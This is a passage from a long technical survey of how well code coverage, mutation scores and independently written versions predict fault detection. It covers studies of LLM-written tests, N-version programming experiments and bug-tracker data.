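Most of the large experiments use mutants because they are plentiful. Groce and colleagues suspect that this overstates the value of coverage. Mutation tools spread mutants evenly over a program, with at least one for nearly every statement, and a test can't detect a mutant in a line it never runs. Each additional line that a suite covers therefore adds mutants that it could detect. Real faults are not spread so evenly, and some consist of missing code.

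A strong correlation between coverage and mutants, plus a strong one between mutants and faults, would not settle the matter either. If both correlations were 0.7 on the usual linear scale, the correlation between coverage and faults could be anything from just below zero to 1:

$$r_{\min} = 0.7\times 0.7-\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)} = -0.02.$$

Two studies of mutants and real faults came to opposite conclusions. René Just and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults from five Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found that mutant detection correlated moderately to strongly with real fault detection, more strongly than statement coverage did, and that the correlation remained significant after controlling for coverage. Mike Papadakis and colleagues (2018) took 231 of these faults and, for each one, sampled 10,000 test suites at each of 20 fixed sizes. They found moderate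 to strong correlations when they ignored suite size, but negligible to weak ones when they fixed it.

Groce and colleagues read the 2014 study as showing mainly that suites that detect more faults also detect more mutants. But a tester who uses the mutation score needs the reverse, that suites that detect more mutants also detect more faults, which is much harder to show.

The 2018 study has a statistical problem, which Chen and colleagues work out in detail. A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, so one of the two variables takes only the values 0 and 1. If p is the chance that a sampled suite detects the fault, and the mutation score follows a normal distribution, the correlation between them cannot exceed

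$$r_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where φ is the standard normal curve and z is the point with a share p of the distribution above it. The limit is 0.8 when p is one half, and 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. It approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because if nearly every suite detects the fault, hardly any variation is left to correlate with anything.

For one fault in the Closure compiler, only 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A random tenth of the pool misses all 23 only about 9% of the time, so the probability p of detecting the fault is 0.91, and no correlation with detection can exceed 0.56. At the same suite size, this limit is below 0.1 for 15% of the 231 faults, so even a perfect relationship would look like no relationship for those faults.

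Fixing the size doesn't always lower the correlation, either. For one fault in the Lang library, which only one test in the pool detects, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.70 at fixed sizes and 0.39 when the sizes varied. If size were inflating the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the figure for this fault too. The same formula does not undermine Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, because they correlated coverage with the share of thousands of mutants detected, not with a yes-or-no outcome. The objections about artificial suites and cause and effect still apply to their study.

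Chen and colleagues offer a measure that avoids these correlations, which they call probabilistic coupling. Take a test goal g, such as running a particular line or detecting a particular mutant, and a real fault f. The coupling is

$$P(\text{a test detects } f \mid \text{the test satisfies } g).$$

Suppose ten tests run a faulty line and one of them exposes the fault. The coupling between running the line and exposing the fault is then 0.1. If two tests detect a mutant of that line and one of them also exposes the fault, the coupling for the mutant is 0.5, so a tester who aims to detect the mutant is much more likely to find the fault than one who aims only to run the line. Automated tools ran the faulty FFmpeg line five million times without exposing the fault, so the coupling over those runs was zero.

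For each fault, Chen and colleagues take the goal with the highest coupling, so that the many goals in unrelated parts of the program don't dilute the result. Over the 231 faults, this maximum closely approximated the chance that a suite satisfying all the goals would detect the fault. The measure takes little computation once researchers have recorded which tests satisfy which goals, but it requires known faults. It can help them judge whether coverage or mutants make better goals, but they can't use it to grade a suite for a program whose faults are still unknown.

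### Tests that language models write

Language models now write many tests, and researchers usually grade those tests by coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier experiments on such tests, this time with real faults. The study used 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, and ran two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 13 settings in total.

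The study used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a corrected version. Each setting produced one suite from the faulty version of each method and another from the corrected version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite detects the fault if at least one of its tests passes on the corrected method and fails on the faulty one.

Tests written from the corrected code imitate regression testing, in which the code works today and the tests should catch a later change that breaks it. For these tests, Zhao and colleagues compared the models with one another, using one data point for each of the 13 settings. The share of faults detected had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how close the points lie to a straight line) of 0.86 with average branch coverage, 0.62 with statement coverage and 0.86 with the raw mutation score. For branch coverage, Kendall's τ was 0.76.

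Suite size does not explain the result. When Zhao and colleagues kept only five or ten randomly chosen tests per suite, the correlation for branch coverage stayed at about 0.86; with three tests, it was 0.68. They think size mattered more in the earlier experiments because those suites were drawn at random from a whole project's tests, so a larger suite automatically covered more of the program. A model that writes tests for a single method, by contrast, writes more of them when the method has more behaviour to check.

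The correlation of 0.86 rests on only thirteen points, however. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, and may be too narrow because it treats the settings as independent although two of the models appear twice. The 0.86 figure also gives every method equal weight. When Zhao and colleagues pooled the branches of all methods, which gave more weight to methods with many branches, the correlation was 0.54 and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

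Within a single model, the correlations between coverage and fault detection were typically below 0.2. To calculate them, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods with the suites that the model had written for them, and checked whether draws with higher coverage also had more detected faults. However, this compares different sets of methods rather than better and worse suites for the same method. Some methods are easy to cover but have subtle faults, which alone would weaken the correlation.

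The contrast between 0.86 and 0.2 makes sense if coverage reflects the model's general ability. A stronger model writes tests that reach more branches and have better checks, so its suites have higher coverage and catch more faults. Coverage can then help someone choose between models without being the reason one model's tests catch more faults. Gopinath and colleagues likewise found a strong relationship when they compared whole projects, perhaps because careful developers write tests that both cover more code and catch more faults.

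### A test that asserts the fault

When the models wrote their tests from the faulty code, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was weak in every comparison, including the one across models. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the reason with `StringUtils.equals`, a method that should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The result should not depend on which Java type holds the text, such as `String` or `StringBuilder`. The faulty version calls Java's built-in string comparison, which returns false whenever the other object is not a `String`.

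The same model, with the same instructions, wrote one of these checks from the corrected code and the other from the faulty code:

```
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both checks call the method with the same inputs, so they run the same lines. On the faulty method, the check with `assertTrue` fails and exposes the fault. The check with `assertFalse` passes, and will fail once somebody repairs the method. Its input reaches the fault and makes the method return a wrong answer. Only the oracle is wrong, because the model based it on what the code does instead of what it should do.

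Mutation testing can't solve this problem. It requires tests that pass on the current program, so it would discard the check with `assertTrue` and keep the one with `assertFalse`. A suite full of checks like the second could get an excellent mutation score, since it would detect almost any departure from the faulty behaviour.

Counting the checks in a test suite doesn't help to judge its fault detection either. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) used ten model configurations and four prompts to generate 4,000 test suites for 100 Python classes. Suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.27), as did suites with more tests (−0.31). These correlations compare suites from models that write tests very differently, so they don't mean that adding a check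 to a suite makes it worse.

In this study, mutation score had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. These correlations are not strong evidence against coverage, because they mostly reflect how little coverage varied. Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. Low variation can sharply reduce a correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.6 drops to about 0.15 if the spread of one measure shrinks to a fifth and the scatter around the trend stays the same.

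The study does establish that line coverage can't rank tests once nearly all of them reach the maximum, as tests written by modern models do on small classes. Only about half of the 4,000 suites completed mutation testing, and for the two DeepSeek configurations fewer than one in five did. Al-Ahmad and colleagues calculated coverage and mutation scores only for the suites that finished, so the scores don't represent everything the models wrote.

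### Coverage of the requirements

Coverage doesn't have to take its list from the code. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how many of the requirements in a written task description the tests address. One of their examples asks for a function `rounded_avg(n, m)` that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and returns it in binary. If n is greater than m, the function should return −1. Here is a faulty solution:

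```
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    total = sum(range(n, m + 1))
    count = m - n + 1
    return bin(round(total / count))
```

A test with n = 1 and m = 5 passes with the correct result, binary 11 (decimal 3), and runs every statement. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the missing check, because the function returns a binary zero instead of −1, but it doesn't increase code coverage. If the items to cover are the three sentences in the task description, the third remains uncovered until somebody writes that second test.

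Deciding whether a test covers a sentence is harder than deciding whether it runs a line of code. Tambon and colleagues ask a language model whether a test follows from the task description and record the probability it assigns to "yes". They then increase the weight the model gives to one sentence and ask again. If the probability rises enough, they count the sentence as covered. The method is imprecise, and they had to tune the threshold on examples because changing the weights adds noise.

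An experiment on whether the measure helps testers used programs with faults that an initial set of tests had missed, 88 from the HumanEval+ benchmark and 68 from LiveCodeBench. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, then wrote additional tests. In one condition it received the faulty program with the uncovered lines marked, and in the other it received the task description with the uncovered requirements marked.

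| Benchmark and guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, uncovered lines | 54 of 88 | 16 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+, uncovered requirements | 81 of 88 | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench, uncovered lines | 35 of 68 | 16 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench, uncovered requirements | 52 of 68 | 39 (57.4%) |

A fault counts as triggered if some test makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and as detected if some test also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. The gap between the two columns comes from the oracle, the part of a test that checks the output. On HumanEval+, the model triggered 54 faults when guided by uncovered lines, but for 38 of them it failed to write a check that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. When guided by the requirements, it triggered more faults and detected a larger share of them.

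Some of this improvement may come from working from the description rather than from the coverage measure. The model that worked from uncovered lines had faulty code in its input, and Zhao and colleagues' example shows how easily a model copies a fault into its tests. Also testing the model with the plain description, without any marks, would separate the two effects.

Tambon and colleagues also found evidence that the measure has some value of its own when they took random subsets of the benchmarks' existing tests and controlled for the number of tests. With three tests on HumanEval+, covering all the requirements rather than none raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when one language model measured the coverage, and by 15 when another did. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points, and they shrank as the number of tests grew. All these programs are short solutions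 to programming exercises with a few sentences of requirements each, so it is not yet known whether the method works on a long specification.

The two kinds of guidance also found partly different faults. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by uncovered lines detected 4 faults that the tests guided by uncovered requirements missed, but missed 31 that those tests detected. A list of requirements also has gaps, because a case that the description doesn't mention can't appear as uncovered.

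### Coverage as a target

All these correlations come from measuring sampled or generated suites. They show which suites tend to detect more faults and can help someone choose between suites or between models, but they don't show what happens when a manager tells a team to reach 90% coverage.

A coverage target changes how people write tests. A team could meet it by testing code that it had neglected, and would probably find some faults in the process. It could also meet it by calling every function without checking the results. How often teams do one or the other depends on deadlines, incentives and code review, which are absent from experiments that draw test suites at random from a pool. A strong association between coverage and fault detection in existing suites could therefore disappear once people are rewarded for coverage.

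Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers state which causal explanation they have in mind and run more experiments with developers. Experiments that vary whether programmers write tests before or after the code come closer to what they recommend, and records of defects after release show which defects real teams' tests missed. But to measure the effect of a coverage target, an experimenter would have to give one to a random selection of teams and not to the others, then count the faults each team's tests miss.

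## Experiments on tests and programs that share an author

A test consists of an input and the result its author expects, so a test suite is a second, partial statement of the specification. A test exposes a fault only when the program's output differs from the expected result. If the tester and the programmer misunderstand the specification in the same way, the program's wrong output matches the expected result and the test passes.

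Suppose a function should decide whether three points fit inside a circle of radius r. The programmer believes that the smallest circle containing three points is always the one that passes through all of them:

```
def fits(a, b, c, r):
    return circumradius(a, b, c) <= r
```

A function should return true if three points fit inside a circle of radius r, but its programmer wrongly believes that the smallest such circle always passes through all three points. For (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so the function returns false when r = 6. It should return true, because a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) also contains the points. A tester with the same belief writes "false" as the expected result, so the test passes, and this first test already covers 100% of the function. More tests from this tester won't reveal the error, because the belief is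 correct for triangles with no obtuse angle, and the tester repeats the mistake on the rest.

The best data on how often two people make the same mistake come from multi-version (or N-version) programming, in which a vote among several programs, written separately from one specification, determines each output. This works well only if coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, are rare. Some engineers also proposed using a second version as an oracle, by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agree. This check can miss a fault when both versions fail on the same input.

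### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar data, evaluates 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It produces 241 true-or-false results for each input.

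The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

The 27 versions then ran on one million random inputs. The oracle was a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's or if it raised an error. Six versions never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

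Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* uses these individual rates to calculate that, if the versions failed independently, at least two would fail together on 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence against it was much stronger than that level suggests.

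Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Version 3, from the University of Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Being taught in the same classroom can't explain this overlap, and every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

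### What the faults had in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the specification required. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

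These are failures of understanding, and a programmer who misunderstands the problem is likely to repeat the mistake when working out the expected result of a test. Other faults were slips. One programmer wrote `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which made that version fail 1,297 times. The programmer presumably knew which coordinate belonged there, so even a test by the same person could have caught the slip.

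Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Many faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They were connected by the computation the programs performed on a particular input, not by any one faulty statement. The paper concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent such faults.

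### The critics and a later experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose multi-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so the quotations are ones that Knight and Leveson selected. The critics called the development process casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

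Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with reported failure rates. The UCLA researchers had published no test of independence, and counting identical faults is no substitute, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less freedom than Knight and Leveson's short specification did. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence.

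A critic argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The critic's objection has more force for testing than for voting, because if the program's output and the expected result are wrong in different ways, the test fails and somebody investigates.

Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later helped to repeat the NASA experiment. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) describe how 34 teams of four students in Hong Kong each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the versions ran on 100,000 random inputs. Only four versions failed on any of these inputs. There were 57 coincident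 failures, each involving two versions, whereas the NASA versions had more than 21,000 on about 920,000 inputs. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to a stable specification, better-trained programmers and a cleaner procedure.

They did not test for independence, but their failure counts allow a rough check. The expected number for a pair is the product of its two failure counts divided by 100,000:

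| Pair of versions | Coincident failures expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| All pairs | 63 | 57 |

The total is close to what independence predicts, although one pair failed together three times as often as predicted and another never did. With so few failing programs, this is weak evidence for independence in general, but it does show that the tenfold excess of 1986 doesn't occur in every experiment.

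Shared mistakes were also common in Hong Kong before the acceptance tests. Thirteen of the 34 teams made the same type of error in setting the display mode. Four forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, a step that 11 of the NASA teams had missed 17 years earlier. The tests that caught these mistakes came almost entirely from the NASA project, not from the teams.

Voting can still help when versions fail together. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that the average majority vote of three versions from the 1986 experiment fails 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. For the Hong Kong versions, Cai and colleagues report an improvement of 900 to 20,000 times. This is too high because their calculation counts each coincident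 failure in only one group of three, while every pair of versions belongs to 32 such groups. A direct count from their data gives an improvement of about 460 times.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why programs can fail on the same inputs even when their authors had no contact. According to the summary in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), different teams tend to find the same inputs easy or difficult.

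Let the difficulty d(x) be the share of all possible authors whose program would fail on input x. Two authors chosen at random both fail on x with probability d(x)². If p(x) is the probability of input x and d̄ is the average failure rate, then over all inputs

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x p(x)\,d(x)^2 = \bar d^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(d).$$

The second step uses the definition of variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If failures were independent, there would be only the first term, d̄². The variance is zero when all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, even programs written by people who have never met fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

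The variance can easily be the larger term. If the average failure rate is 1% and failures are independent, the chance that both authors fail on an input is 0.01%. Suppose instead that half of all authors fail on each of 2% of inputs, and nobody fails on the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5%, fifty times higher. If one author fails on an input, the other has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

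To apply this to testing, we can treat the second author as a tester who has to work out the correct result for x. We assume that the tester comes from the same population as the programmers, and that two people who get an input wrong arrive at the same wrong answer. The second assumption is safe for a yes-or-no result, which can be wrong in only one way, but doubtful for a long calculation. With these numbers, on an input where the program fails, the tester will miss the fault half the time, while programmers who test their own code with the same misunderstanding will miss it every time.

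How much additional tests help depends on whether a tester's errors are correlated. If each tester had an independent 50% chance of getting each difficult input wrong, ten tests on such inputs would all miss the fault only about once in a thousand times. But in the circle example, half of the testers hold a false belief and get every difficult input wrong, so ten tests from one tester miss the fault as often as one test does, 50% of the time. Adding a second, independent tester reduces this to 25%, while more tests from the first tester don't reduce it at all.

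Knight and Leveson made the same argument informally. They thought people who construct test data would probably make the same errors as programmers. They cited an experiment with eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures.

### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to authors who work by different methods. If the methods A and B have difficulties d_A(x) and d_B(x), the chance that both authors fail is

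$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar d_A\,\bar d_B + \operatorname{Cov}(d_A, d_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two authors who use different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if method A has trouble with one 2% of the inputs and method B with a different 2%, the two authors never fail together. If half of the difficult inputs are the same for both methods, the chance that both authors fail is 0.25%, half the chance for two authors who use the same method. This is the case for deliberately choosing different methods instead of hoping that separate people will think differently.

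A tester of the circle function could follow this advice by trying many possible centres on a fine grid, instead of using a formula for the radius, and checking whether all three points lie within r of any one centre. This method can fail on other inputs, for example when r is barely large enough and the grid skips the only centre that works. But it has no special trouble with flat triangles, where the formula goes wrong.

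The second method helps only if the inputs it makes difficult differ from those the first makes difficult. Changing the programming language may not achieve this if the difficulty lies in the geometry. No method will help if the programmer and the tester both rely on the same wrong sentence in the specification.

### Tests written after the code

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, can also affect which inputs testers choose. A programmer who thinks the code works may mostly try inputs on which it does. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, which tend to test their own code on ordinary inputs and check the results weakly. Writing the tests before the code is a traditional remedy, because there is no code yet to confirm.

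Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (*On the risk of coding before testing*, 2026) measured how much a language model's own faulty code harms the tests it writes next. They used five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) on three collections of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). To collect faults, they had each model write ten solutions to every task. They kept solutions that returned wrong results and discarded those that crashed or failed more than half of the collection's own tests. If several solutions to a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

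In one workflow, the faulty solution appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and the next message asked for tests. In the other, the model wrote tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description.

Tests written with the faulty code in view detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Konstantinou and colleagues describe this as a comparison between testing after and before coding, but they varied whether the model could see the code. A model that wrote its tests before the code in the same conversation might do better or worse than 25%.

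Coverage would not have revealed the difference, because average line coverage was between 95% and just over 99% for every model in both workflows. The number of tests doesn't explain the difference, and the tests from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the expected results were better, though they did not check this directly. That explanation would fit what Zhao and colleagues found when models wrote tests from faulty code.

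Adding the task description did little to offset the harm from seeing the code. Models given both detected only about 2 percentage points more faults than models given the code alone. Asking a model to summarise the code, reason step by step or verify its tests afterwards didn't eliminate that harm. On MBPP, even deliberately vague descriptions produced better tests than the original description plus the code, by 11 to 14 points on average.

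The percentages depend on how the researchers selected the faults. They favoured subtle faults and excluded crashes, which need no expected result to detect, so both workflows would probably detect more of the faults in ordinary code. The tasks are also much smaller than industrial software. Even the better workflow missed three-quarters of the faults. Some of those were probably misunderstandings of the description that the model repeated in the tests, since the same model wrote the code and the tests, but others may have been missed because no test reached them.

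### Whether a different model helps

If a model repeats its own mistakes, a developer could have one model write the code and another write the tests. That helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another leaderboard, where random guessing would give 13%.

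Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. In the same way, a test whose expected result comes from a second model can pass a program that makes the same mistake as that model.

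Models also made similar errors in two narrower experiments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

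Results from exam questions and forecasts may overstate how common shared errors are in software. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one of them is often tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because the good models would all be marked wrong for choosing the right answer. A program can be wrong in many more ways, so experiments on code are more relevant.

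Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. Voting among five programs raised average reliability (the chance of passing every test for a problem) from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share dropped below 30% when all the programs in a vote came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Almeida and colleagues, who paired programs by 14 models and by people, likewise found gains that depended on the task, the programming language and the generation settings.

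In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. Five coding agents, tools in which a language model writes, runs and revises code, wrote the programs using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

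Most of the faulty versions had the fault described at the beginning of this section, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language did not prevent it. Among pairs of failing versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent helped a little. Among all pairs of failing versions, 87 of 158 from different agents (55%) had identical failures, compared with 34 of 52 from the same agent (65%). Ron and colleagues traced some of the other failures to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson attributed none of their common faults to the specification.

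Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, because the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. Much of this drop comes from one bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures and which the other two members of a group can outvote.

The voting results fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Suppose one of the 18 is the program under test, and one of the other 47 versions, picked at random, supplies the expected results. The second version would have the same fault 17 times in 47, or 36% of the time, so a second model would expose the fault about two times in three. The grid of possible centres should expose it whichever model wrote the program.

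## Records of failures in deployed software

Bug trackers and accident investigations record some of the faults that developers' tests missed and users later encountered. Researchers have compared these records with test coverage to see whether well-covered code fails less often after release.

### Coverage and later bugs

In *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) studied 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to 238,000 lines of code. For each project they chose a release at least six months old, ran its tests, and counted the bugs that developers had recorded against that release and resolved. Combined line and branch coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%.

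Projects with higher coverage didn't have noticeably fewer bugs. Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.06 between coverage and number of bugs (p = 0.56). Larger projects tended to have more bugs and lower coverage, so Kochhar and colleagues also divided the number of bugs by the lines of code. The correlation between coverage and bugs per line was 0.16, which wasn't statistically significant either.

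They did find a significant correlation of −0.36 between the number of bugs and coverage divided by complexity, where complexity is roughly the number of decision points in a program. But large projects have high complexity and many bugs, so dividing by complexity is enough to produce a negative correlation. The correlation disappeared when they used bugs per line instead of the number of bugs.

Among the 33,798 individual files, ρ was −0.02, and Kochhar and colleagues concluded that coverage has no impact on bugs at that level. Their counts are more favourable to coverage than this suggests:

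| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 0.27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 0.22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 0.16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 0.14 |

Files with at least 80% coverage had about half as many bugs per line as files with less than 30%. The correlation is tiny partly because the 841 recorded bugs were in at most 2.5% of the files. Even if those had been exactly the files with the lowest coverage, ρ could not have been stronger than about −0.27.

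Kochhar and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for a file's complexity, how often it had changed and how many other classes it uses. Each additional percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs. They call this effect very small, but it adds up to about 26% fewer bugs at full coverage than at none. The 100 projects had about 2,270 bugs in total, but the file data are incomplete because the researchers could trace a bug to a file only if a developer had mentioned the bug's identifier when committing the fix.

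Two earlier studies that Kochhar and colleagues summarise also had mixed results. Mockus and others found that files with higher coverage had slightly fewer defects in a call-centre product from Avaya, but more defects in Windows Vista. Ahmed and others found only a weak correlation between coverage and later bug fixes. However, parts of a program that at least one test ran needed half as many fixes as parts that no test ran.

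### Why bug counts can mislead

A bug tracker records the faults that users notice and report, and popular software has more users to report them. Suppose two projects start with 100 faults each. Thorough testing removes half of the popular project's faults, and users report 60% of the remaining 50, so its tracker shows 30 bugs. The obscure project has few tests and keeps all 100 faults, but its users report only 10 of them. The better-tested project therefore has three times as many recorded bugs, even though it has half as many faults.

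Kochhar and colleagues' regression does not include how many people use each project. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) studies Debian, a large collection of free software, and argues that widely installed programs get more defect reports regardless of how many defects they contain. Developers may also write more tests for code that has caused trouble or that they expect will. Either effect could hide a real benefit of testing.

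Comparing files within one product removes the differences in popularity between projects. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, Gren and Antinyan (2019) studied a telecommunications product with over two million lines of code. They selected 680 files that unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, covered either completely or not at all throughout a year of development. They counted the defects that those tests missed. The count includes defects that later rounds of testing caught, so many of them never reached a customer.

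The correlation with defects was −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. Gren and Antinyan squared these figures and concluded that coverage explains 2.9% and 3.6% of the variation in defects, which makes the association look weaker than it is. Their rank-biserial correlation compares every covered file with every uncovered one. A value of −0.17 means that the share of pairs in which the uncovered file had more defects was 17 percentage points larger than the share in which the covered file had more.

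Even this modest association may not be due to testing, because short files are easier to cover completely and have less room for defects. Gren and Antinyan did not adjust for file size or complexity because the product's designers, when asked how they chose what to test, gave no sign that either influenced them. The selection also leaves out all partly covered files, so a team can't use the result to decide whether to raise coverage from 60% to 80%.

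### Error handlers that nobody had tested

A single coverage figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of code. If 50 of a program's 1,000 statements handle errors, tests can reach 95% coverage without running any of them, even though those 50 may be disproportionately important.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They took bug reports from 2010 or later with a priority of "major" or higher. They left out reports where the person who reported the failure was also assigned to fix it, since these probably came from testing. They then picked about 40 of the remaining reports at random for each system, 198 in total.

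Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected a problem that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Only about a quarter of the other 150 failures involved mishandled errors. These figures imply that about 54% of the failures in the sample that involved a mishandled error were catastrophic, compared with 3% of the rest.

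The 44 mishandled errors fall into three groups. (Yuan and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to these counts.)

| Problem in the error handler | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| A trivial mistake, such as ignoring the error | 17 |
| A fault specific to the system that any test running the code would have exposed | 11 |
| A more complex fault | 16 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests of error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 28 of the 48 catastrophic failures (58%). The 11 in the middle row are the best evidence for coverage here, because full statement coverage of the handlers would have exposed their faults. One of these failures occurred in HBase, a database that divides its tables into regions and assigns each region to a server. The faulty handler ran only if a server died at a particular moment during the assignment, but it shut down the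 whole cluster every time it ran. Random tests of the complete system would rarely produce that sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues think that starting from the handler and looking for a test that triggers it may work better than injecting errors at random.

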